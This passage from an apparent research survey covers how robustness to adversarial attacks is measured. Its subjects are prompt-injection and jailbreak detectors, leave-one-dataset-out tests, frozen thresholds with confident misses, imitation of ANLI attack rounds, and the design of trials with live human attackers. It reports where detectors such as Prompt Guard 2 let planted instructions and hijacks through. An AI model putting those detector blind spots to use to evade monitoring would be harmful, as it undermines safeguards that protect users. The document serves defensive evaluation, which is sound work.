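Model E, the shuffled control, trains on as many attacks as model C, but some of them come from the same round as the test. It scores 7 points higher than model C on round 2, and this gap is the effect of training only on past attacks. A further control would train model A for as many steps as model C, because more data usually also means more training.

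The comparison has to exclude a model's score for any round in which that model was the target. The same caution applies to models closely related to the target, as RoBERTa's scores on the later ANLI rounds showed.

Comparing the models attack by attack makes small gains easier to detect. Suppose models B and C give different verdicts on 100 of 1,000 attacks, and C is right on 60 of them and B on the other 40. C's gain is then 2 points, with a standard error of about 1 point. If the two scores were treated as coming from separate samples, the standard error would be about 2.2 points and the gain would look like noise.

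#### What counts as ordinary data

Akhi's experiments show why the controls and the false alarms matter. Training on a quarter of the data gave 76.2% accuracy on the full test set, about the same as training on all of the data. That test set mixes the held-out types with familiar kinds of attack and harmless prompts. On a test set containing only the two main missing types and harmless prompts, adding 24 examples of those types to the training data raised accuracy from 66.7% to 96.5%.

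But Akhi then found that adding the 24 examples had cut the detector's accuracy from 92.0% to 9.3% on harmless texts that used encodings it hadn't been trained on, apparently because it had learned to treat encoded text as an attack. The main test, which used ordinary harmless prompts, would not have revealed this. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) therefore includes a separate test set in which the harmless prompts contain suspicious wording.

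### Holding out a whole dataset

Many collections of attacks on chatbots are not divided into rounds. Researchers can still run a leave-one-dataset-out test, in which they train on every data source but one, evaluate on the one left out, and repeat this for each source.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Max Fomin did this with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations as it processes a prompt. The 18 datasets contained about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and included jailbreaks, prompt injections, harmful requests, attempts to extract a secret password, and harmless prompts. Two datasets shared the same setup, so Fomin merged them, leaving 17 sources to hold out.

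The results are AUCs. An AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Language model | Cross-validation | Dataset held out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
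| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

For Llama, the probe ranks about one pair in 250 the wrong way round under cross-validation, but about one in 11 on a new dataset, where its AUC is 0.912.

Results for single datasets are hard to predict. When InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool outputs, was held out, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of its attacks at the default threshold, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

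#### Recognising the source instead of the attack

Six of the 17 sources contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. A classifier can label every prompt from these 11 sources correctly just by recognising the source. A separate classifier identified the right dataset 96.6% of the time, compared with about 5.6% for guessing. Single-label datasets explain only part of the gap, which still averaged 12.5 points on five datasets that contain a real mixture of both labels.

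Fomin also looked for the features behind the gap. Of the 50 most influential features in one version of the Llama probe, 14 lost much of their weight or reversed direction when Fomin left a particular dataset out of training. But deleting these 14 changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, perhaps because other features carry the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that they cause the gap.

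Seven standard remedies did little. The changes below are in percentage points, averaged over the held-out datasets.

| Remedy | Change |
|---|---|
| Penalise features that reveal the dataset (adversarial training) | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight datasets by the inverse of their size | −1.0 |
| Weight datasets by the inverse square root of their size | −0.5 |
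| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless prompts | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Delete dataset-dependent features (on Gemma) | +0.7 |

None of the remedies comes close to solving the problem, although these changes can't be subtracted from the 8.4-point gap because they appear to be in accuracy and the gap is in AUC. The most informative remedy is the second, which removed the directions that identify the dataset. It raised accuracy on one set of email attacks by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4 points. The signs of a prompt's source seem to overlap with the signs of an attack, so removing the first damages the second.

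#### How far "held out" goes

The result depends on which datasets similar to the held-out one stay in training. When Fomin held out one dataset at a time, the Llama probe got 71.1% right on two sets of plainly harmful requests. When he held out both sets together, accuracy fell to 44.6%.

Detectors sometimes do well even on kinds of attack left out of their training. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tested a detector on four families of attacks that try to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions, leaving each family out of training in turn. The detector caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks with no false alarms. However, all four families have the same goal, and the harmless prompts in training and testing came from the same pool. A detector could do very well by learning to recognize that pool, without learning much about attacks.

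A leave-one-dataset-out test also breaks the first TESSERACT rule, because the training data include attacks collected after the held-out ones unless the held-out dataset is the newest. As Fomin points out, the test measures a static change of source, not robustness to attackers who adapt. Two datasets can differ in authors, format and purpose at once, while successive attack rounds may share all of these and differ only in the target. The 8 to 16 points are therefore an estimate of how much cross-validation overstates a detector's performance, not of how much performance the detector will lose in the next round.

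### Freezing the threshold

AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a deployed detector needs one. In Fomin's tests, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. Choosing the best one for each test set uses information that developers won't have when new attacks arrive. Goehausen and Sousa (2026) avoid part of this problem in *Gate AI* by using a single threshold for 16 benchmarks, though they choose it on held-out portions of the same benchmarks.

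In *Confidently Wrong*, Md Anas Biswas used a stricter procedure to test three published detectors: ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. Biswas set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in one dataset, then used the same threshold on all the other datasets. The first four rows of the table give false-negative rates, the share of real attacks that a detector lets through.

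| | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Prompt Guard 2, 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses: direct injections (same dataset as the threshold) | 55% | 53% | 84% |
| Misses: jailbreaks | 14% | 1% | 8% |
| Misses: scams and misinformation planted in documents | 65% | 22% | 90% |
| Misses: planted instructions that hijack the model's task | 69% | 69% | 97% |
| False alarms: harmless documents | 40% | 15% | 3% |
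| False alarms: harmless prompts with suspicious words | 46% | 19% | 13% |

Only three of the five shifts Biswas counts change the attacks, because one is the dataset used to set the threshold and another contains no attacks. Miss rates don't always rise under these three shifts. All three detectors miss more than half of the attacks in the original dataset and do much better on jailbreaks, which are close to what the detectors were built to catch.

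ProtectAI-v2 lets through 69% of the hijacks and also flags 40% of harmless documents. With its threshold raised until it flags only 1% of those documents, it misses 99% of the hijacks. No threshold would make it useful here, because it scores harmless documents about as high as attacks, so it would need better training. The general-purpose language model that Biswas tested as a detector also missed most of the hijacks, but because its frozen threshold was in the wrong place. It usually scored hijacks above harmless documents (its AUC was 0.909), so developers could correct the threshold using a sample of the new harmless documents.

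#### Confident misses

When these detectors missed an attack, they assigned a probability near zero to it being one. Biswas averages $1-p$ over the missed attacks, where $p$ is the detector's estimated probability of an attack. This average was between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were enough misses to measure it.

Some of this follows from the thresholds, which are between 0.004 and 0.028. Any attack missed at a threshold of 0.004 has a $1-p$ above 0.996. But the missed attacks' average $p$ was lower still, at about 0.001 to 0.007, which is below the threshold by a factor of two to thirty. A system that sends only uncertain cases to a human reviewer would therefore miss them.

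The usual check on a detector's confidence doesn't reveal the problem. A detector is well calibrated if, for example, 10% of the texts that it scores around 0.1 are attacks. The standard calibration error sorts texts into bins by score and averages the discrepancy:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \mathrm{conf}_b-\mathrm{acc}_b\rvert .$$

Here $n_b$ of the $N$ texts fall into bin $b$, $\mathrm{conf}_b$ is their average score, and $\mathrm{acc}_b$ is the share of them that are attacks. If a detector confidently misses $m$ attacks, those attacks add at most $m/N$ to the error, however dangerous they are.

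For scams and misinformation in documents, the test set had 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents. The larger Prompt Guard 2 had a calibration error of 0.907 on the attacks alone, but 0.062 on the full set. A detector that scored every text 0 would miss every attack and still have an error of only $60/838$, or 0.072, on the full set. With ten times as many harmless documents, its error would be below 0.01.

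Biswas also ran the planted instructions on two language models with no other defence, where they worked in 41% and 43% of cases. The attacks that the two larger detectors missed worked about as often as the ones they blocked. The document results come from a single source with 210 attacks and may not hold for other documents.

### Which way each mistake pushes the result

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes and found at least three in every paper. The table lists the mistakes that matter most for backtests, including some specific to attack rounds.

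| Mistake | Effect on the result |
|---|---|
| Near-copies or the same writers on both sides of the boundary | Robustness looks too high |
| Training data newer than the test attacks | Usually too high |
| Threshold or training settings chosen on the test data | Too high |
| Harmless texts from a different source or period than the attacks | Usually too high |
| More attacks in the test data than in real use | Precision and F1 too high, share of attacks caught unaffected |
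| Doubtful examples removed from the test data | Usually too high |
| Published detector that may have trained on similar attacks | Too high |
| No control for extra data or training | Carry-over looks too large |
| Attacks selected against the tested model or a close relative | Robustness looks too low |
| Random labelling errors in the later round | Carry-over looks too small |
| Only one training run | Could go either way |

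Results from published detectors are easy to misread because an attack type is held out only if the detector wasn't trained on it. ProtectAI-v2 scored 93.6% on the test where Akhi's own detector scored 75.5%, and it caught every encoded attack. Akhi thinks ProtectAI-v2 was trained on more types of attack, in which case the types in this test weren't new to it.

If a share $\delta$ of the test labels in a two-label task is wrong at random, a model with true accuracy $a$ has a measured accuracy of $a(1-2\delta)+\delta$. The measured difference between two models is therefore the true difference multiplied by $1-2\delta$. With 5% wrong labels, a true gain of 10 points is measured as 9.

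Random variation between training runs can be larger than the effect being measured. Akhi trained each detector three times from different random starting points. The standard deviation was 3.3 points for the main model and more than 10 points for two smaller ones, so a 5-point carry-over in a single run would be very weak evidence.

Even a backtest that avoids these mistakes has one remaining bias, because recorded attacks don't change in response to the model being tested. Liu therefore treats the detection rates in such tests as upper bounds, since an attacker who knows the detector would look for attacks it misses.

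## A worked case: imitating past human attacks to resist later ones

Sinha and colleagues tested their hypothesis on recorded attacks, using ANLI's first round as the past attacks and its second and third rounds as the future ones. They trained one BERT-Large classifier on round 1 and the older SNLI and MNLI data, and trained others on the same data plus imitations of round 1 from a text generator. The comparison is fair in one respect, because attackers in the later rounds were not targeting BERT.

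The best imitations raised accuracy by about 11 points on each later round. The reason is less clear, because the generator's only data about the attackers came from round 1, and the first classifier had trained on that data too.

### Two generators

The generator is T5, a language model that turns one text into another. It is about as good at NLI as BERT-Large (91% versus 89% on MNLI). With a much stronger generator, a gain could have come from the generator's own knowledge of the task rather than from what it had learned about attackers.

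In the simpler method, direct imitation, T5 learns to produce the hypothesis that a writer composed for a given premise and label. It then generates up to 100 new hypotheses per example, each of which keeps the label T5 was given. The classifier, already trained on round 1, trains further on these hypotheses.

One premise mentions a film that had a very limited release in 1996. T5 was prompted to write a contradiction and produced a sentence saying the film "was widely released in 1994". This does contradict the premise, but BERT answered "neither", both before and after training on round 1. However, the method doesn't check the labels. When Sinha and colleagues rated 100 imitations themselves, only 39% had the right label, compared with about a third expected from random labels.

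The second method, imitation with controlled exploration, steers T5 towards the intended label as it writes:

1. Train T5 on round 1 to produce the hypothesis from the premise, and also to predict the label from both texts.
2. Freeze T5. Train a small classifier, a single layer, to predict the label from T5's internal activations.
3. Freeze the small classifier and give T5 a premise from round 1.
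4. Adjust T5's parameters in ten small steps that make the small classifier more confident of the intended label.
5. Let T5 write the next word or part of a word, and return to step 4 until the hypothesis is complete.
6. Restore T5's earlier parameters and move on to the next example.

Step 4 only works if the small classifier is usually right, and a single layer is unlikely to be right about attacks that fool much larger models. The researchers therefore generated hypotheses from the same examples that the small classifier had trained on. T5 memorised many phrases from these examples, but most premises have several hypotheses, and some randomness in the choice of words led T5 to mix them. For example, it combined the round 1 hypotheses "The Nassau County population increased from 2010 to 2016" and "The Crystal Mountain Resort is a tourist destination" into "Crystal Mountain population increased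 from 2010 to 2016."

Steering brought the share of correct labels to 78% and took about 100 GPU hours per run. The two methods also differ in how the classifier trains. Controlled exploration trains it on both the imitations and the real round 1 data, repeating the real examples until there are as many of them as imitations. A difference between the two methods' scores could therefore come from this mixing rather than from the generator.

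### The baselines

Three baselines alter round 1 attacks or generate new ones without learning to write as people do. TextFooler replaces the words that most affect a model's answer with similar ones. For example, it changed "wolves are hunting dogs" to "wolfe are hunting dogs". BERT-Attack also replaces words, but uses BERT to suggest the substitutes. CT-GAN trains a generator and a classifier against each other. The hypotheses it generates are mostly fragments copied from the premise, so they are usually mislabelled unless the intended label is "follows".

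Two other baselines use the same generators as the main experiment, but trained on SNLI and MNLI, whose writers were not trying to fool a model. These baselines are the most informative because they are meant to change only the examples T5 imitates.

### Scores on Adversarial NLI

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs. Every classifier had the older data and round 1.

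| Added training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.1 | 32.5 | 29.4 |
| TextFooler edits of round 1 | 24.1 | 27.9 | 30.3 |
| BERT-Attack edits of round 1 | 35.1 | 29.0 | 31.3 |
| CT-GAN, from round 1 | 26.8 | 29.5 | 29.5 |
| Direct imitation of ordinary data | 22.9 | 28.1 | 29.4 |
| Controlled exploration, from ordinary data | 33.9 | 33.7 | 33.5 |
| Direct imitation of round 1 | 48.2 | 39.1 | **40.2** |
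| Controlled exploration, from round 1 | **50.1** | **43.4** | 39.9 |

BERT trained only on round 1 scored slightly below chance (33.3%) on round 2 and clearly below it on round 3. The best imitation scores were 10 points above chance on round 2 and 7 points above it on round 3, each from a different generator. About 4 of the 11 points gained on round 3 only brought BERT up to chance, which a model can reach without learning anything about attacks. Controlled exploration from ordinary data reached chance on round 3 but did not exceed it.

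Current models do much better on round 3. Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026), in *The ROI of Small Examples*, tested six open models from the Qwen, Phi and Gemma families. With only an instruction, the models scored between 45.5 and 61.5 macro F1, and one reached 66.8 with 24 solved examples in its prompt. ANLI has been public for years, so these models may have seen it in training. Sinha and colleagues kept the classifier fixed to measure the effect of the data alone.

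#### Compared with training on the real attacks

Before any training on round 1, 73% of the round 2 attacks and 71% of the round 3 attacks fooled BERT. Training on round 1 reduced the round 2 figure to 67% and left the round 3 figure at 71%. Adding the best imitations of round 1 reduced the figures to about 57% and 60%, so the imitations helped more against the later rounds than round 1 itself had.

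The imitations even did slightly better on round 3 than real attacks from round 2. When Sinha and colleagues trained BERT on both earlier rounds, which added more than 45,000 examples written by people, it scored 38.4% on round 3. Adding imitations of both rounds raised this to 42.3% with direct imitation and 42.8% with controlled exploration. These gains of about 4 points are much smaller than the 11 points in the main experiment. They are also smaller than the 5-point gap between Sinha and colleagues' 38.4% and the 33.4% that Nie and colleagues got from BERT with the same real data.

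#### How certain the gains are

Direct imitation gave steady results, with standard errors of 0.3 and 0.4 points on the later rounds. The 43.4% from controlled exploration has a standard error of 2.9 points, so single runs had a standard deviation of about 5 points. The limited size of the test sets adds to the uncertainty.

The reported errors for the baseline without imitations are only 0.03 to 0.05 points. On a test of 1,000 attacks, this would mean that three runs differed by about one answer, which is so little that these figures may be in a different unit from the others.

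It is also unclear how Sinha and colleagues decided when to stop training the model on round 1. They report choosing the version that did best on round 1's validation set, but elsewhere they mention "the ANLI dev set". If that set included the later rounds, the choice used information that would not have been available after round 1.

The gains, if real, are against recorded attacks. They don't show whether the new classifier is harder to fool for an attacker who can adapt to it. Such an attacker would keep using the attacks that still work, which include more than half of the old round 2 attacks.

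### Hate speech

For hate speech, the past attacks come from round 2 and the future attacks from rounds 3 and 4. The hate speech texts have no separate premise, so the generator received the first half of a text and wrote the second half. The scores are AUCs, with standard errors over three runs.

| Added training data | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.76 ± 0.001 | 0.78 ± 0.003 | 0.77 ± 0.001 |
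| TextFooler edits | 0.78 ± 0.011 | 0.77 ± 0.012 | 0.76 ± 0.009 |
| BERT-Attack edits | 0.78 ± 0.013 | 0.76 ± 0.015 | 0.77 ± 0.017 |
| Direct imitation | 0.84 ± 0.013 | 0.77 ± 0.034 | 0.76 ± 0.018 |
| Controlled exploration | 0.83 ± 0.032 | 0.80 ± 0.024 | 0.79 ± 0.018 |

Direct imitation raised the AUC by 0.08, about six standard errors, on the round it imitated, but didn't raise it on later rounds. Controlled exploration raised it by 0.02, about one standard error, on each later round. Chance could easily produce gains of that size, so the hate-speech results are not good evidence of carry-over.

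The paired edits that Vidgen and colleagues collected in round 2 may have been poorly suited to direct imitation, because the two texts in each pair are nearly identical but have opposite labels. T5 often wrote something close to the wrong text in the pair, such as a compliment to Arabs with the label "hateful".

### The number of human attacks

Sinha and colleagues also varied how many round 1 examples the direct-imitation generator learned from and how many imitations it wrote. The table shows selected results from both experiments.

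| Human examples | Imitations | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 33.0 | 27.8 | 28.9 |
| 500 | 10,000 | 37.1 | 30.8 | 32.6 |
| 1,024 | 10,000 | 42.7 | 36.5 | 36.1 |
| 4,096 | 10,000 | 43.3 | 37.8 | 37.1 |
| 8,192 | 10,000 | 44.5 | 36.6 | 36.6 |
| All 16,946 | 1,000 | 36.5 | 31.6 | 36.2 |
| All 16,946 | 10,000 | 41.8 | 32.3 | 36.3 |
| All 16,946 | 100,000 | 42.9 | 36.5 | 37.0 |
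| All 16,946 | 850,000 | 48.2 | 39.1 | 40.1 |
| All 16,946 | 1,600,000 | 43.9 | 37.9 | 38.7 |

The paper lists the scores of 48.2%, 39.1% and 40.1% at the end of the series with 10,000 imitations, which suggests that more human examples keep helping. But it lists the same three scores for 850,000 imitations in the other experiment, where the run with 10,000 imitations did worse. If the scores belong to the 850,000 run, human examples beyond the first thousand or so made no clear difference, and the best scores came from writing many more imitations. Even the benefit of more imitations is uncertain, because the classifier in that run was usually at its best after seeing about 30% of them.

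Only the generator had fewer examples to learn from. Each classifier had already trained on all of round 1, so we cannot conclude that a thousand human attacks are enough for a defence.

### The loss on ordinary examples

The imitations made the classifier worse at the tasks it had originally learned. Accuracy is again in percent.

| Training data | Round 1 | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older data | 21 | 90 | 86 |
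| Plus round 1 | 44 | 82 | 77 |
| Plus TextFooler edits | 24 | 13 | 7 |
| Plus direct imitation | 48 | 74 | 69 |
| Plus controlled exploration | 51 | 75 | 66 |

Controlled exploration gained 11 points on round 2 attacks and lost 11 points on MNLI, compared with training on round 1 alone. For a system whose inputs are a mixture of the two, it would therefore improve overall performance only if more than half of the inputs were attacks.

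Training on attacks doesn't have to reduce accuracy on the older data this much. Nie and colleagues trained BERT on the older data and round 1 together instead of one after the other. Its scores on the three rounds were nearly identical to those Sinha and colleagues got without imitations, but its accuracy stayed at 91.3% on SNLI and fell by less than half a point on MNLI. Mixing the older data back in might also have prevented much of the loss from the imitations.

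The 7% MNLI score in the TextFooler row is so far below chance that the model must be choosing wrong answers systematically. Training on many mislabelled edits may be part of the reason, but a mistake in coding the labels could have the same effect. Until someone explains this result, the TextFooler baseline is weak evidence about word substitution.

### Three measures that did not predict usefulness

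Researchers usually judge synthetic attacks by how closely they resemble real ones, how many of their labels are correct and how often they fool a model. Sinha and colleagues found that none of these guaranteed a benefit against later rounds:

- **Similarity.** They used MAUVE, a measure of how closely two collections of text resemble each other. TextFooler's edits were more similar to the round 2 attacks than the direct imitations were, yet only the imitations helped.
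- **Correct labels.** TextFooler's edits had the right label in 51% of cases, against 39% for direct imitation.
- **Attack success.** Among the correctly labelled examples, TextFooler's edits fooled the classifier trained on round 1 in 98% of cases, against 87% for direct imitation and 88% for controlled exploration.

A classifier can learn from imitations with only 39% correct labels if the errors are spread evenly, though it needs a lot of them. Each of the two wrong labels then appears on only about 30% of examples, so the right label is still the most common.

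All three counterexamples depend on TextFooler, whose results are suspect. Sinha and colleagues also calculated correlations between each measure and the classifiers' accuracy, and none was statistically significant. However, their significance levels correspond to samples of only three generators for label accuracy, four for attack success and about seven for similarity. With three data points, a correlation would have to exceed 0.99 to be significant.

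Attack success correlated with accuracy on rounds 1 to 3 at −0.98, −0.76 and −0.57, so generators whose attacks succeeded more often tended to be less useful. The p-value printed beside −0.98 is 0.20, but with four data points it should be 0.02. The three measures may therefore be more informative than the study suggests, but the study does establish that none of them can replace testing on later attacks.

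### Explanations without a shared attack process

Imitations of round 1 can't contain more information about the attackers than round 1 itself. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the imitations help because a model learns a pattern better from repeated, slightly different examples. If so, the rounds share some patterns, and imitation makes them easier to learn.

One of their results fits this poorly. Training on round 1 reduced the success rate of held-out round 1 attacks from 78% to 56%. Faithful imitations of those attacks should also have become less successful, but the success rate of direct imitations rose from 76% to 87%, and that of controlled exploration from 78% to 88%. These figures are based on at most 39 and 78 hand-checked examples, so the increases may be noise, but a drop to 56% would have been visible. The researchers take the high success rates as a sign that the imitations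 contained something the classifiers had yet to learn. The rates could also mean that the imitations differ from real attacks in ways that affect BERT's classifications.

#### Regularisation and longer training

Regularisation is anything that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. BERT-Large can easily memorise much of round 1, and a stream of varied, partly mislabelled examples could prevent this regardless of their content. The first 1,000 imitations raised accuracy on round 3 from 29.4% to 36.2% but lowered it by 8 points on round 1 and 1 point on round 2, which suggests regularisation. If BERT were learning the attackers' habits, it would probably improve on round 1 first.

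The baselines rule out the simplest version of this explanation, because the edits by TextFooler and BERT-Attack are also varied and often mislabelled, and they didn't help on round 2. The imitations of ordinary data would be a better control, but the one that used direct imitation scored 22.9%, 28.1% and 29.4%, almost the same as a BERT that never trained on round 1 (22%, 27% and 29%). The extra training seems to have erased what BERT had learned from the attacks, so this baseline can't show how regularisation affects a model that retains that learning. A fairer control would mix the real round 1 data into every run.

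To test whether longer training alone would have been enough, Sinha and colleagues continued training on round 1. Accuracy on that round's validation set never rose above its early peak of 40.8%, while it reached 42.2% with training on imitations. But both accuracies fluctuated by several points during training, and the 1.4-point difference is within the sampling error. They ran this check only on round 1, so it doesn't show whether longer training would have helped on later rounds.

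#### A shared style of writing

A model may also have learned how ANLI's writers phrase things. Nie and colleagues trained and tested a RoBERTa model on ANLI's hypotheses without the premises. A hypothesis alone doesn't determine whether it follows from its premise, so any score above chance must come from the writers' habits of wording, such as using more negation in contradictions.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
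|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, hypotheses only, trained on ANLI | 51.0 | 42.6 | 41.5 |
| RoBERTa, hypotheses only, trained on SNLI and MNLI | 33.1 | 29.4 | 32.2 |
| BERT, best imitation scores | 50.1 | 43.4 | 40.2 |

A model given only the hypotheses, without their premises, did about as well as the best imitation-trained classifiers. The wording habits it used seem particular to ANLI, because a model trained on SNLI and MNLI hypotheses scored no better than chance. These results don't prove that the imitations worked through style, because the hypothesis-only model was trained on all three rounds and its scores don't show how much of round 1's style recurs in later rounds. Testing a model trained only on round 1 hypotheses and their imitations would show that.

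The existing baselines can't show whether the gain comes from style or from attack tactics, because imitations of SNLI and MNLI lack both and word substitution damages the wording. Familiarity with the subject matter is a less likely explanation. The imitations of human attacks are full of phrases from Wikipedia, such as "film directed by" and "the 2010 census", but the edits of round 1 used the same Wikipedia premises and didn't help. The gain on round 3 was also as large as the gain on round 2, although five-sixths of the round 3 test attacks are about other kinds of text.

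Any style shared by the writers in all three rounds would come from following similar instructions on the same platform. Imitating it would only help against people writing under those instructions, because someone attacking a deployed model from outside would have no reason to write like an ANLI annotator.

#### General synthetic data

Training data can also help without imitating any attacker. *VAULT* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) used a large language model to write hypotheses for SNLI premises. The team kept those that fooled a small RoBERTa model and that three other language models all labelled as intended, then retrained on them over several rounds. Accuracy on ANLI rose from 75.0% to 81.0%, although the training data contained no human attacks. The starting score is far above the 31.1% that Nie and colleagues reported for a larger RoBERTa trained on more data, so the two groups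 can't have measured the same thing, and only the direction of the change is informative.

A model can score in the mid-forties on ANLI without imitating attackers. Kazoom and colleagues also cite a T5-Large model that scored 45.7% after training only on GNLI, a large set of general synthetic NLI examples. Controlled exploration from round 1 works out to about 44% over the three test sets combined. The comparison is imperfect because the classifiers differ and a large language model wrote GNLI, whereas Sinha and colleagues avoided stronger generators.

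#### Successful and failed attempts

Most of the attacks that the generators imitated were unsuccessful. In round 1, Nie and colleagues collected about 19,000 examples, of which 18.3%, or roughly 3,500, were verified model errors. They put 2,000 of these errors into the development and test sets, which left about 1,500 among the 16,946 training examples, or about one in eleven. BERT answered most of the other training examples correctly.

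This makes a better control possible with existing data. One generator would be trained on the verified successes and another on an equal number of failed attempts. The same pool of writers wrote both sets, under the same instructions and from the same kind of premises, so the sets share a style and differ mainly in whether the attempts worked. If imitating the failures helped as much on rounds 2 and 3 as imitating the successes, the benefit would have little to do with what makes an attack succeed. There are probably enough successes for this, since the direct-imitation generator did about as well with 1,024 examples as with 8,192.

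## Testing with fresh attackers

Sinha and colleagues measured their gains on attacks that people had written against other models. If training on imitations had removed some errors and created others, those recorded attacks might not have exposed the new errors. Fully testing whether learning from past attacks protects a model against future ones requires people to write new attacks on the retrained model while seeing how it responds.

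Researchers need people to attack both the retrained model and a comparison model under the same conditions, because the number of successful attacks depends on how skilled the attackers are, what they earn and how many tries they get. Recorded attacks put the model they originally targeted at a disadvantage. Fresh attacks avoid this because people aim them at each model separately and failed attempts count too.

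### The design

The two models should differ only in the training under test. One learns from the past attacks, the other from the same number of ordinary examples. The remaining rules keep everything else equal:

- Chance decides which model each person attacks. Otherwise the better attackers might end up with the same model.
- The attackers don't know which model they have. Someone who has heard that a model is especially robust may give up early.
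- Both groups get the same source texts, instructions, number of tries and pay.
- Other people, who don't know which model the writer was attacking, check the correct labels. This matters more as models improve, because a writer who can't find a clear error has a reason to submit a doubtful one.
- If the models are detectors, the researchers first set both to the same rate of false alarms. A detector that blocks everything would otherwise win.

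The main outcome is the fooling rate. It can be misleading when an attacker needs only one success, as someone trying to get past a filter often does. Suppose training lowers the fooling rate from 30% to 25%, and attempts succeed independently. An attacker then needs an average of 4 attempts per success instead of 3.3. After ten attempts, 94% of attackers have succeeded at least once, compared with 97% before training.

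In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) therefore propose measuring whole sessions. Their attacker failure rate is the share of attackers who never succeed, and they also count the attacks needed per success. They assume that the distribution of attacks depends on the defence, so each defence must be tested with its own attackers. To recruit attackers, they built an online game in which players try to extract a password from a chatbot, and collected 279,000 attacks. A program can check whether the chatbot revealed the password, which avoids disputes over how to label the results.

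#### Time per success

The time attackers spend working is a useful measure when successful attacks are rare. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to reject story continuations in which a character gets injured. They compared four versions, all trained on the same total number of examples. The first trained only on ordinary story excerpts, and each later version added one more kind of attack to the training data.

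Each contractor attacked a randomly chosen version every working day without knowing which one. Two other people checked each success, and a third broke ties. With a software tool, contractors needed 13 minutes per success against the first version and 26 against the last. In a smaller experiment without the tool, the times were 20 and 44 minutes, a 2.2-fold increase (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.5).

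An ordinary test would have missed this difference, because all four versions let through only two or three of 2,447 injurious texts. But the contractors attacked in much the same ways as the people who had written the training attacks, so the doubling may not hold for other methods. The researchers also attacked the classifiers, using different strategies, and found more blatant failures than the contractors had.

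### How many attempts a test needs

To detect a fall in the fooling rate from $p_1$ to $p_2$, each model needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent attempts. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to a power of 80%, which means an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. For a fall from 30% to 25%, this gives $7.85 \times 0.3975 / 0.0025$, or about 1,250 attempts per model.

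Attempts by the same person aren't independent, because some people are better attackers and many reuse an idea that worked. If each person makes $m$ attempts and the correlation between two attempts by the same person is $\rho$, the required number of attempts grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. With ten attempts per person and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9.

| Attempts per person | Attempts per model | People per model |
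|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| 10 | 2,370 | 237 |
| 50 | 7,360 | 147 |

Asking each attacker for more attempts reduces the number of attackers needed, but never below $n\rho$, which is 125 here. A study with 30 attackers per model can't reliably detect a fall of this size, however many attempts each one makes.

More robust models need larger tests to detect the same proportional improvement. Detecting a one-sixth fall in the fooling rate takes about 1,250 independent attempts per model if the rate starts at 30% and falls to 25%, but about 4,700 if it starts at 10%.

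### A small trial with new attackers

Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, came close to this design. They worked on question answering, in which the model answers by marking words in a passage. Each worker faced one of four RoBERTa models, chosen at random, and didn't know which one. Workers earned 20 cents per question plus 50 cents for each confirmed model error, and could write at most 50 questions. An expert checked every question that fooled a model.

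The table compares the results with those from a test on recorded attacks, which earlier writers had aimed at a RoBERTa model. The scores on recorded attacks measure how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one, and 100 is a perfect score.

| Training data | Score on recorded attacks | Fooling rate with new attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 26.4 | 20.7% |
| Plus 30,000 human attacks | 53.1 | 17.6% |
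| Plus 315,000 synthetic questions | 58.0 | 8.8% |
| Plus another 1.5 million synthetic questions | 57.8 | 12.3% |

Scores on recorded attacks were misleading for both main changes. Adding human attacks doubled the score on recorded attacks from the same collection but lowered the fooling rate by only 3 points. Adding synthetic questions halved the fooling rate, though it raised the score on recorded attacks by only 5 points.

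The trial was small, with 30 to 40 workers and 705 to 820 questions per model. If the correlation within each person's attempts was 0.1, the standard error of the difference between two fooling rates would be about 3 points. The halving would then be nearly three standard errors, which is fairly convincing. The 3-point fall from adding human attacks could easily be due to chance, as could the higher rate with the largest amount of synthetic data.

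The generator that wrote the synthetic questions was trained on both ordinary questions and human attacks, so this trial comes closest to testing Sinha and colleagues' idea against people who can adapt. However, it did not include a model trained on equally many synthetic questions from a generator trained without attacks, so it can't show whether imitating attacks caused the gain. Bartolo and colleagues also used six other models to correct or discard doubtful synthetic answers, which may account for part of the benefit.

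### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

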